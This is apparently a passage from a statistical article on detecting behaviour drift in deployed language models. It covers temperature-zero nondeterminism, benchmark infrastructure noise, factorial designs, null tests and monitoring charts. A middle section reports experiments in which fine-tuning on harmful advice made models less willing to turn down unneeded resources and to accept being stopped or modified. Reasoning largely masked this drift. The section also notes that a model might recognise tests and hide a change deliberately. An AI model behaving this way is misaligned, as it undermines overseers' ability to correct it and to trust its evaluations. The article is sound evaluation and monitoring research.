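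Counting failed requests as wrong answers makes sense for someone choosing a provider, but in a drift check it can make the model's behaviour appear to change. If 6 percent of April's requests fail and the company marks them unacceptable, a model with a true rate of 85 percent scores 79.9, which accounts for the whole drop in the opening example. The company should record failed and cut-off replies separately. Deleting them would make the score too high, because long replies to hard questions are more likely to hit a time limit.

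### Why replies vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the likeliest next token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by sending the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

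The replies separate in four steps:

1. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.
2. The server adds up thousands of numbers to calculate each token's probability. It processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software groups the additions differently for different batch sizes. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, other people's requests can slightly change the probabilities.
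3. A slight change matters when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64.
4. After the first different token, the model is continuing a different text, and the two replies can reach different answers.

Large providers also route requests among many servers. Servers with different types or numbers of GPUs, the processors that run the model, may group the additions differently.

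Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result every time, and it argues that ordinary language-model servers also give identical results until the batch changes. With code that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, that code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The results still depend on the type of GPU, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to remove that limitation.

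A company with such servers could detect very small changes by checking whether replies stay identical, because any difference would prove that the weights, software or hardware had changed. But a harmless software update would also change the replies, so the company would still have to measure whether the model behaved worse on average.

### Rounding acts like another sampling seed

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding affects scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They did this in BF16, a common number format that keeps between two and three significant digits, and in FP32, which keeps about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of the score, in points, across the 12 combinations.

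| Model | AIME'24 (30 maths problems), BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500 (500 maths problems), BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write much longer replies and so have more chances to diverge. The 9.15 is a standard deviation, although the abstract's phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" sounds like the gap between the best and worst results. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst must differ by at least 17.5 points.

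This is alarming mainly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, while the other test has 500. If rounding changes the replies to different problems independently, the standard deviation should be √(500/30) = 4.1 times smaller on the larger test. Averaged over the four models, it falls from 4.3 points to 1.1, a factor of 4.0. The match is partly luck, since the tests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that rounding noise can be treated as part of the reply noise, which shrinks with more questions and replies.

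It is doubtful that testers who use BF16 need substantially more runs for the same statistical confidence, although Yuan and colleagues, who also tested temperature 0.7, concluded that they may. For the first model in the table, averages of 16 replies per AIME'24 problem had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 replies, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. If the reply variance is 0.1, sampling noise alone would produce 1.4 points with 16 replies and 0.7 with 64. A more precise format makes a score easier to reproduce with the same sampling seeds, but doesn't bring it closer to the model's long-run average, because the score is still based on the same number of replies.

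Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents varied across repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified even at temperature zero, so setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need to repeat a test.

### Infrastructure noise in agent tests

An agent works inside a computer environment that can fail. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) that it tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the model under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the recommended amounts (p < 0.01).

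Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The test had become easier because agents could now install large software packages or run programs that need a lot of memory.

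On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations match. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, but hasn't measured how much.

Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and now gives every task eight hours. It treats any change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the tests, because the old and new scores are no longer comparable. Faulty tasks can affect scores even more than resources do. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. The ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, so someone comparing them on the old version would have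 put them in nearly the same order. But a company that tested an unchanged agent on the old version in March and the corrected one in April could have measured a 12-point improvement.

A memory limit or an overloaded server, unlike rounding, tends to push many scores in the same direction, so its effect counts as session noise.

### Which settings to report separately and which to sample

Reasoning, tools and scaffold are usually fixed factors, like temperature and the system prompt, so the company should report a score for each value it uses. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page does this for scaffolds by reporting each combination of model and agent program. Batch size, the server that handles a request, and the time of day are random factors, so the company should sample the mix its users encounter.

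The provider can be treated as a fixed condition or as a source of variation to average over. A company that has a contract with one provider needs the model's score at that provider. A company that uses a routing service, which picks a provider for each request, needs an average weighted by how often the service picks each one. Even when the provider is fixed, the score has to be sampled over time, because the provider can change its software without notice.

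Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, treat GPU type, temperature and other sampling settings as sources of random variation, and average each score over ten configurations of them. They report that this lowers the standard deviation between repeated measurements on HumanEval from 1.67 points to 0.28. Averaging any ten independent runs would lower it to 0.53, so much of the improvement comes from the number of runs. An average over several temperatures also doesn't measure how the model behaves at any single temperature, which is how people use it.

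The paper miscalculates how many evaluators a test needs. For a margin of 4 points and 80 percent confidence, it gives 28, but its formula gives 720. With 28 evaluators, the margin would be about 20 points.

Averaging over fixed settings can also hide a failure in one of them. Suppose the company uses its model in eight settings, and April's version loses 20 points in one and nothing in the others. The average falls by only 2.5 points. If the company runs the opening suite of 360 replies once a month in each setting, and the variance components from the pilot apply, it would detect the fall in the average about one time in four. If it tests each setting separately, with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, it would almost always detect the 20-point drop. (Tests on deliberately changed models have found drift that appears only with reasoning off.)

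Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST advise testers to vary prompts, environments and infrastructure deliberately, and to report the worst outcomes as well as averages.

### Screening seven factors in eight runs

Suppose the company wants to examine the model version and six settings, each with two values. A full factorial design has 2⁷ = 128 combinations, or 46,080 replies if the company runs the opening suite in each. Finney (1943), in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*, worked out the theory of fractional designs. The smallest one for seven factors has eight runs:

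| Run | Version | Reasoning | Tools | System prompt | Temperature | Provider | Output limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | on | on | long | 1 | second | high | 85 |
| 2 | April | on | on | short | 0 | second | low | 85 |
| 3 | March | off | on | short | 1 | first | low | 85 |
| 4 | April | off | on | long | 0 | first | high | 65 |
| 5 | March | on | off | long | 0 | first | low | 85 |
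| 6 | April | on | off | short | 1 | first | high | 85 |
| 7 | March | off | off | short | 0 | second | high | 85 |
| 8 | April | off | off | long | 1 | second | low | 65 |

The runs cover all eight combinations of the first three factors: version, reasoning and tools. To set the other four, the company codes each factor's two values as −1 and +1 and multiplies columns, following the rule in *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*. The system prompt is version × reasoning, temperature is version × tools, provider is reasoning × tools, and the output limit is the product of all three. In run 4, for example, April and reasoning "off" are both +1, so the system prompt is +1, meaning the long one.

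Each factor's *contrast* is the average of the four runs with one value minus the average of the four with the other. Every other factor takes each of its values twice in each group of four, so its average effect cancels. With the pilot's reply and session noise, the standard error of a contrast for the suite score is 1.3 points. It would be 2.6 points if the company instead used the eight runs for one baseline and seven changes of a single factor each. The fraction leaves no spare runs for estimating this error, so the company has to estimate it from a pilot or by repeating some runs.

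In the table, April's runs average 75 and March's 85, a contrast of −10. The contrasts for switching reasoning off and for the long system prompt are also −10, and the other four are zero. The company might conclude that the new version is 10 points worse everywhere and that it should shorten its system prompt.

In this made-up example, April's version loses 20 points whenever reasoning is off, which is an interaction between version and setting. The system prompt has no effect, but it looks harmful because both runs with April's version and reasoning off use the long prompt. Statisticians call this *confounding*. The estimated effect of the system prompt combines its own effect with three interactions: version with reasoning, tools with output limit, and temperature with provider. The estimated effect of the version likewise includes the interaction between reasoning and system prompt.

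The same eight scores could come from a model that hasn't changed. If both versions lost 20 points when reasoning was off and the prompt was long, only runs 4 and 8 would score 65, as in the table. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) explains that such an experiment can't identify which of the confounded effects caused a difference. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, warns against testing seven factors in eight runs for this reason.

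Two more runs are enough to separate the likely explanations, as long as the other four settings don't matter:

| Explanation | April, reasoning off, short prompt | March, reasoning off, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| April's version fails with reasoning off | 65 | 85 |
| April's version fails with the long prompt | 85 | 85 |
| Both versions fail with reasoning off and the long prompt | 85 | 65 |
| Version, reasoning and prompt each cost 10 points | 75 | 75 |

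If the company has no shortlist of explanations, it can repeat all eight runs with every factor switched to its other value. Across all 16 runs, the contrast for the system prompt drops to zero, because interactions between two factors no longer affect the contrasts of single factors. NIST calls this a resolution IV design. Interactions between two factors can still be confounded with each other, so the company would need further runs to be certain that the interaction is between version and reasoning.

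For a drift check, it is usually better to run both versions in every chosen combination of settings than to treat the version as another factor in the fraction. With eight combinations of seven settings, this also takes 16 runs. The company can then analyse the change in score between versions. Anything that affects both versions equally, such as a prompt that works badly without reasoning, cancels out of the average change. Each setting's contrast estimates how much the change depends on that setting. This estimate can still mislead if April's version fails only under two conditions at once, such as with both reasoning and tools off, because a third, harmless setting would then appear to matter. With four or fewer factors, including the version, the company can avoid this problem by running every combination, which takes at most 16 runs.

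## Tests on models changed by a known amount

The company's minimum detectable change comes from a formula, which will be wrong if it leaves out a source of variation and irrelevant if the questions don't test the behaviour that changed. The company can check its whole procedure by trying it on models that it knows have or haven't changed. On an unchanged model, the procedure should raise false alarms no more often than its stated rate, and on a deliberately changed model, it should raise an alarm. Both trials are necessary because a procedure that never raises an alarm, or always does, would still pass one of them.

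### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan ran both kinds of trial on the suites from the opening example. He used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. To change them by known amounts, he fine-tuned them on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same for each share.

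He then tested three behaviours that have nothing to do with medicine:

- Self-interest: 30 questions in six paraphrases each, about whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require.
- Oversight: 30 questions in six paraphrases each, about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified.
- Harmful requests: 35 single requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, which the model should refuse.

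Every model answered every prompt twice at temperature 0.7, and another language model judged the replies.

Kaplan measured drift against the version trained only on correct advice, not against the original model. Harmless fine-tuning can also change behaviour. Training on correct advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points on Llama and by 31 points on Qwen with reasoning off. A comparison with the original models would have included these drops in the measured effect of the harmful answers.

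### Readings from unchanged models

For the null test, Kaplan compared the two sets of replies from each of 40 combinations of model and setting. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. A correct 95 percent interval should exclude zero in about 2 of 40 cases.

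Forty comparisons can't determine a false alarm rate very precisely, since 2 false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 17 percent. Pooling all 120 comparisons narrows the range to 0.5–7 percent, which is good evidence that the intervals allow for enough reply noise within a session.

Kaplan also had the judge score 600 replies a second time, and it gave the same label to 98.5 percent of them. In six comparisons on self-interest, the judge's inconsistency caused 2 to 16 percent of the variance, and the models' randomness caused 73 to 96 percent. The rest, at most 25 percent, came from changes that differed between questions. Kaplan concludes that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

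This doesn't contradict Messing's finding that judges were the largest source of error in his safety data, because he compared three judges and Kaplan used one throughout.

A better judge could still help, because a judge's errors can make a real change look smaller. On a test set of medical answers, the same judge labelled every correct answer safe but detected only 77 percent of the harmful ones, so a true rise of 10 points in harmful answers would appear as 7.7 points. Scoring the replies twice doesn't expose such errors, because the judge repeats them.

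### How small a change the suites could find

The table gives the minimum detectable change, in points, for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

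The differences between rows on self-interest mostly come from how often each model gave the acceptable answer to begin with. Qwen gives it about 95 percent of the time with reasoning on and 85 percent with it off, and Llama gives it 63 percent of the time. The variance of a single reply is therefore 0.05 for Qwen with reasoning on, 0.13 for Qwen with it off, and 0.23 for Llama.

Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point change in self-interest in the noisier models would take about 50 to 140 questions (30 × (6.5/5)² to 30 × (10.8/5)²). By the same arithmetic, the harmful-request suite would require about 170 to 760 single requests.

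These measurements also provide a check on the invented pilot from earlier, which assumed an 85 percent acceptance rate. Without session noise, the pilot's components give a minimum detectable change of 7.8 points, within the range of 6.5 to 8.0 points that Kaplan measured for Qwen with reasoning off.

Kaplan calculated the precision after running the experiments, so he didn't use it to choose the number of questions. The figures are still useful because they depend on the spread of the results, not on how much drift he found. But when the spread is estimated from 30 questions, a stated minimum of 8 points could really be between 6.4 and 10.7, if the question-level differences are roughly normal.

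### Drift that almost disappears when the model reasons

Kaplan's most important result is that the same training produced very different amounts of drift at different reasoning settings. The table shows the change in acceptable self-interest answers, in points, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
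|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With 75 percent harmful answers, a tester who left reasoning on would have found a change of 1.2 points, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. This is a real case of the interaction between version and setting illustrated by the screening example.

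A ceiling effect explains part of the difference between reasoning on and reasoning off, but not most of it. With reasoning on, the version trained on correct advice already gave 97 percent acceptable answers, which left less room for a difference to show. With reasoning off, the score fell by 30 points. The same shift on the logit scale would have lowered it by about 12 points with reasoning on, but the measured drop was a tenth of that.

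Kaplan also measured how far the models' internal activations had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. When 75 percent of the training answers were harmful, the activations had moved 71 percent of the way to those of the fully harmful version, and the answers given without reasoning had moved by the same share. This supports the view that the training changed the model and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. The internal measurement would be an unreliable warning sign by itself, though, because training on correct advice moved the activations about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did, without making the self-interest answers worse.

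Only a trial on a changed model could have shown a company which setting was more sensitive. Null tests would have favoured testing with reasoning on, because the minimum detectable change was only about 3 points. But at 75 percent harmful answers, there was almost no drift in that setting. With reasoning off, the drift was more than six standard errors from zero, even though the measurement was much noisier.

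If a company always runs its model with reasoning on, the change of 1.2 points better describes what its users would see. But companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

The measured drift also depended on how much the model could reason before answering. At 75 percent harmful answers, the drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning, 4.7 points with a limit of 256 tokens, and 1.7 points with a limit of 1,024. The version trained on correct advice also gave fewer acceptable answers with less reasoning, falling from 94.7 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 84.4 percent with none. Removing reasoning between two tests could therefore produce a drop of about ten points even if the model hadn't changed.

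Discarding long replies can also distort the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that reached 8,000 tokens without an answer, and asked again up to three times. The version trained on correct advice reached that limit at least once on 30 percent of prompts. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the version with 75 percent harmful answers showed a detectable drift of 4.4 points. Discarding unfinished replies had probably hidden some of the change.

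### Differences between servers

In the series with reasoning on, Kaplan used different rented servers for the doses from 1 to 99 percent than for the version trained on correct advice, and he changed the type of GPU after the first experiment. Dose and session are therefore confounded in most of that series. The comparisons with reasoning off, and those for Llama, don't have this problem.

He ran the original Qwen in every session as a control, and its readings varied by up to about 3 points between servers. In one comparison, the original Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the first, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6. When he set aside replies that took no position on the question, the difference shrank to 0.3 points and was no longer significant, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the server, the judge's handling of confused replies, or chance.

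The control can correct for a session effect. If the version with 75 percent harmful answers ran on a server where the original model scored 2.8 points too low, its corrected drift would be +1.6 points instead of −1.2. But the correction adds the noise of two more readings.

A session effect of 3 points is too small to explain the drops of 9 to 14 points at the highest doses, or the 29-point difference between reasoning on and off, but it weakens the claim that nothing changed at lower doses. Kaplan gives an equivalence bound of 2.9 points for the version with 75 percent harmful answers, but the bound doesn't account for differences between servers.

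Results also varied more between repeated experiments than expected from their individual intervals. Kaplan measured the drift without reasoning at 75 percent harmful answers in three experiments and found 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. The first result had a 95 percent interval of 21.2 to 39.7, so the second fell just outside it. That interval also included uncertainty from the choice of questions, but all three experiments used the same questions, so that choice can't explain the differences. With reply noise alone, the difference between two results would have a standard error of about 4 points. The gap of 9.5 points is therefore unusual, though it is the largest of the three gaps between pairs of results. All three experiments clearly detected the drift, but its size is less certain than any single interval would indicate.

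### Whether the results apply to other models

Kaplan's paper is a first version by a single author, and both models he tested are small. He caused the drift by training heavily on harmful examples. He didn't test routine updates from a provider, which might instead change many behaviours slightly.

Most doses have only one training run, but three have a second run with a different seed. The drifts in the two runs were 1.2 and 2.3 points for Qwen at 75 percent harmful answers, 12.1 and 12.4 points for Qwen at 100 percent, and 30.6 and 25.3 points for Llama at 100 percent. These pairs agree reasonably well, but three pairs give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. The evidence for the sudden drop from 90 percent harmful answers onwards comes from single runs at 90, 95 and 99 percent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent runs would give, because each larger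 dose contained all the harmful answers in the smaller ones.

The questions were also easy to recognise as tests. Two language models rated how likely each prompt was to come from a test instead of a real user, and the average rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Kaplan found almost no correlation between how test-like a self-interest question looked and how much its answers drifted, but with 30 questions the true correlation could be as high as 0.36 in either direction. He also had no sample of real user questions for comparison. This is some reassurance about accidental drift, but it doesn't rule out that a model would hide a change on purpose.

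### Other trials where the answer was known

Null tests can measure noise and also find faults in the measuring software. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used *speculative decoding*, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the replies have the same probabilities as the full model's own, apart from rounding, so any real difference in quality points to a mistake in the software. Kaplan found two such mistakes this way while developing the method.

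In the finished study, a judge scored replies to 220 prompts from 1 to 7. The difference was +0.05 points for one model, with an interval that included zero, and −0.14 for another, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01, which excluded zero. Kaplan traced the second difference mainly to difficult problems with long replies but couldn't determine its cause. One significant result among a few null tests may be due to chance, so a company that gets one should repeat the test before looking for a fault.

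The same study included two shortcuts that skip part of the model's calculations. The losses they caused were 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements, and 1.07 and 1.67 points in the new ones. The method detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but their measured size changed with the prompts and the sampling method. A known change is therefore reliable for testing whether a procedure detects a change, but less reliable for checking the size it measures.

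Independent researchers Richter, He and colleagues (2024) ran similar trials in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. Their test compared the toxicity of replies in batches of 100. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the altered Llama versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time.

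Richter and colleagues compared each unchanged model with itself 24 times. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent for every model, which means at most one false alarm in 24 comparisons. That result alone couldn't rule out a true rate of 20 percent. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the test keeps the rate at or below the chosen level.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used much larger tests, with up to 25,282 questions. They reran one Llama model under four conditions: with nothing changed, with different serving software, on one GPU instead of eight, and on another type of GPU. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but their one-sided version of McNemar's test showed no significant decline in accuracy under any condition.

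Among compressed models, which store numbers with fewer digits, the test flagged all three with 4-bit weights. It also flagged a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model with a compressed working memory. Finding a drop that small took some luck, because with that many questions and changed answers the test reaches 80 percent power only at a drop of about 0.36 points. The true loss from compression was also unknown, so these results are weaker evidence of sensitivity than a trial on models degraded by several known amounts.

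Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose result never changes when the original model answers them repeatedly with a little randomness. This removed nearly half of the 12,032 questions in one test while keeping 86 to 89 percent of the results that changed under two kinds of compression. The method is risky for measuring safety behaviour, because the most important change may be on a question that the original model always answered acceptably.

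### When the overall score hides the change

Before writing his final suites, Kaplan tried 47 questions covering seven behaviours on the version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful answers. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. Because he had picked these two behaviours for their large drops, he wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher follows up the largest of several results.

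Averaging over behaviours dilutes a confined change just as averaging over settings does. Suppose a suite covers k behaviours with equal weight, and the change in each has an independent standard error s. The overall change has a standard error of s/√k, but a drift confined to one behaviour shrinks to 1/k of its size. With seven behaviours, the minimum detectable changes are:

| What changed | Overall score | Seven separate tests, Bonferroni correction |
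|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 7.4s | 3.5s |
| All seven by the same amount | 1.1s | 3.5s for any particular behaviour |

A company that expects either pattern can use both tests, as long as it allows for the extra chance of a false alarm. Kübler and colleagues compared similar methods in simulations. Pooling all the questions worked best when every task got slightly worse. When only one task got worse, comparing the largest standardised drop with the largest that chance would produce worked better. If a company raises an alarm whenever any of their three tests is significant at 5 percent, the false alarm rate can reach 15 percent.

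Gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Elcock and colleagues found that after models were trained on example solutions, 28 of 60 combinations of model and measure had improved, 30 had got worse and 2 were unchanged. The changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. Gains and losses roughly balanced, but the average size of a change, ignoring direction, was 5 points.

Ignoring the direction of each change prevents this cancellation, but it also makes noise look like drift. If each change has a standard error of 3.1 points, as in the company's opening suite, an unchanged model will show an average absolute change of about 2.5 points. Elcock and colleagues didn't run a null test, so we don't know how much of their 5 points is noise.

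## Repeated measurement of deployed models

A company that tests its model every week collects a series of readings instead of a pair, which can show when a change began and whether it lasted. But each of the 52 tests a year could raise a false alarm, and the readings also include variation between days.

### Variation between days

Suppose the company prepares for monitoring by running the opening suite many times in one afternoon. The scores differ only because of chance in the replies. With the pilot's reply variance of 0.0874 and 360 replies per run, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.56 points. Weekly readings also differ because servers and software vary from day to day. In the pilot, this session component had a standard deviation of 1 point, so weekly readings of an unchanged model have a standard deviation of √(1.56² + 1²), or 1.85 points.

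The afternoon's average also includes the session effect that all its runs share. If the company sets limits three of the afternoon's standard deviations from this average, it will expect a false alarm about once in 370 readings, but the true rate is about one in 38. A larger suite tightens the limits and raises the rate further, to one in seven with 1,440 replies per run.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) build this component into a method for checking whether a hosting company serves an open model faithfully. Their method allows the distribution of replies to differ between periods, and separates a constant deviation from a rare, severe one. They acknowledge that they measured most hosts' average deviation in only one period, so they can't tell how it varies over time for those hosts.

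In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of distinct replies averaged 24 percent of the number of runs. The tests took place in May and June 2025, but the analysis doesn't separate the results by day, and it compares the replies' wording rather than the model's behaviour.

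A baseline for weekly monitoring has to cover many days. Testing at the same hour each Monday makes the readings more comparable, but they then describe the model's behaviour only at that hour on Mondays.

### Control charts and the length of the baseline

Walter Shewhart invented the *control chart* in the 1920s to monitor factory production, and a company can use one to monitor a deployed model. The company first collects baseline readings while it believes the model is unchanged, and calculates their mean and standard deviation. It then plots each new reading and investigates any that lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, and the company knows the true mean and standard deviation, about one in 370 readings from an unchanged model will fall outside these limits.

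In practice, the company has to estimate both values. The table gives the resulting false alarm rate, averaged over many possible baselines.

| Baseline readings | False alarms per reading | Time to collect at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 53 | 10 weeks |
| 30 | 1 in 160 | 7 months |
| 100 | 1 in 280 | 2 years |
| 300 | 1 in 340 | nearly 6 years |

In 1993 the statistician Charles Quesenberry recommended about 300 baseline readings for control charts of single values, far more than the 20 or 30 samples that textbooks usually suggested. Later researchers pointed out that false alarm rates can differ greatly between individual charts even when the average rate is good. With 300 readings, the estimated standard deviation can easily be 8 percent too low or too high, so the false alarm rate can be anywhere from one in 170 to one in 840.

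A company that takes one reading a week needs almost six years to collect 300, and few models stay in service unchanged for that long. The company could instead split its 360 weekly replies into six daily runs of 60, with two replies to each question, and have 300 readings after 50 weeks. Each daily reading is noisier, but the week's average covers six runs instead of one. Until the baseline is long enough, the company can use the wider limits of a prediction interval.

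### Fifty-two tests a year

If the company tests for drift every week at the 5 percent level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. If it compares every week with the same March reading, the tests are correlated because they share that reading's error. The chance then falls to about 63 percent, but the average number of false alarms is still 2.6 a year. A large error in the March reading can produce a run of false alarms that looks like lasting drift.

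Setting the limits at three standard deviations reduces the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly tests to 13 percent. A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests sets them at 3.3 standard deviations and keeps that chance at or below 5 percent. Both choices make small changes hard to detect. If the suite score permanently falls by 2 points, a chart with three-standard-deviation limits takes 36 weeks on average to raise an alarm.

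A *cumulative-sum chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds small lasting changes sooner by adding up evidence from several readings. Each week, the company takes the shortfall from the baseline mean, subtracts an allowance of half a standard deviation (0.9 points), and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum drops below zero, the company resets it to zero. The alarm threshold here is 4.77 standard deviations, or 8.8 points. With a baseline mean of 85, a series might look like this:

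| Week | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 82 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 83 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 82 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 81 | 9.6 |

None of these scores comes close to the Shewhart chart's lower limit of 79.4, but the sum passes the threshold in week 6. A second sum tracks rises. With these settings, both charts average 370 weeks between false alarms. The cumulative-sum chart detects a 2-point fall after about nine weeks, compared with 36 for the Shewhart chart, and both detect a 5-point fall in about three weeks. But the cumulative-sum chart also adds up any error in the baseline. If the baseline mean were one point too high, an unchanged model would set off an alarm about every 30 weeks.

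Other tests remain valid however often the company looks at the results. Many use *e-values*, numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if the model hasn't changed. An e-value is like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed and the company keeps reinvesting the payout, its chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the company multiplies the weekly e-values and declares drift when the product reaches 20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The test of Richter and colleagues, which the company could use to monitor its model's toxicity, uses the same principle.

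One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is to calculate 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5, so the product of the weekly e-values is 15.6 after three such weeks in a row and 39 after a fourth, which is enough to raise an alarm. A single week would need a p-value of about 0.0006. The product also shrinks when the model doesn't change, typically to about 1/23,000 after a year, and a real change would then take a long time to detect. The company can avoid this by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls lower, but then the guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 20 readings apart on average.

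### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of change in deployed models compared only two dates. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on maths, opinion surveys, code and other tasks. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

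| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Code passes the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |

The study also measured normal variation for one task. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27 percent of 1,506 opinion questions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, answers differed between runs on 2.8 percent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Kaplan calls these rates the closest published counterpart of his null test. They leave little doubt that GPT-3.5's answers had changed, but they don't show how much disagreement is normal for GPT-4 or for other tasks. On a medical exam, for example, 12.2 percent of GPT-4's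 answers changed and its accuracy fell by about four points, but there is no repeated run to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

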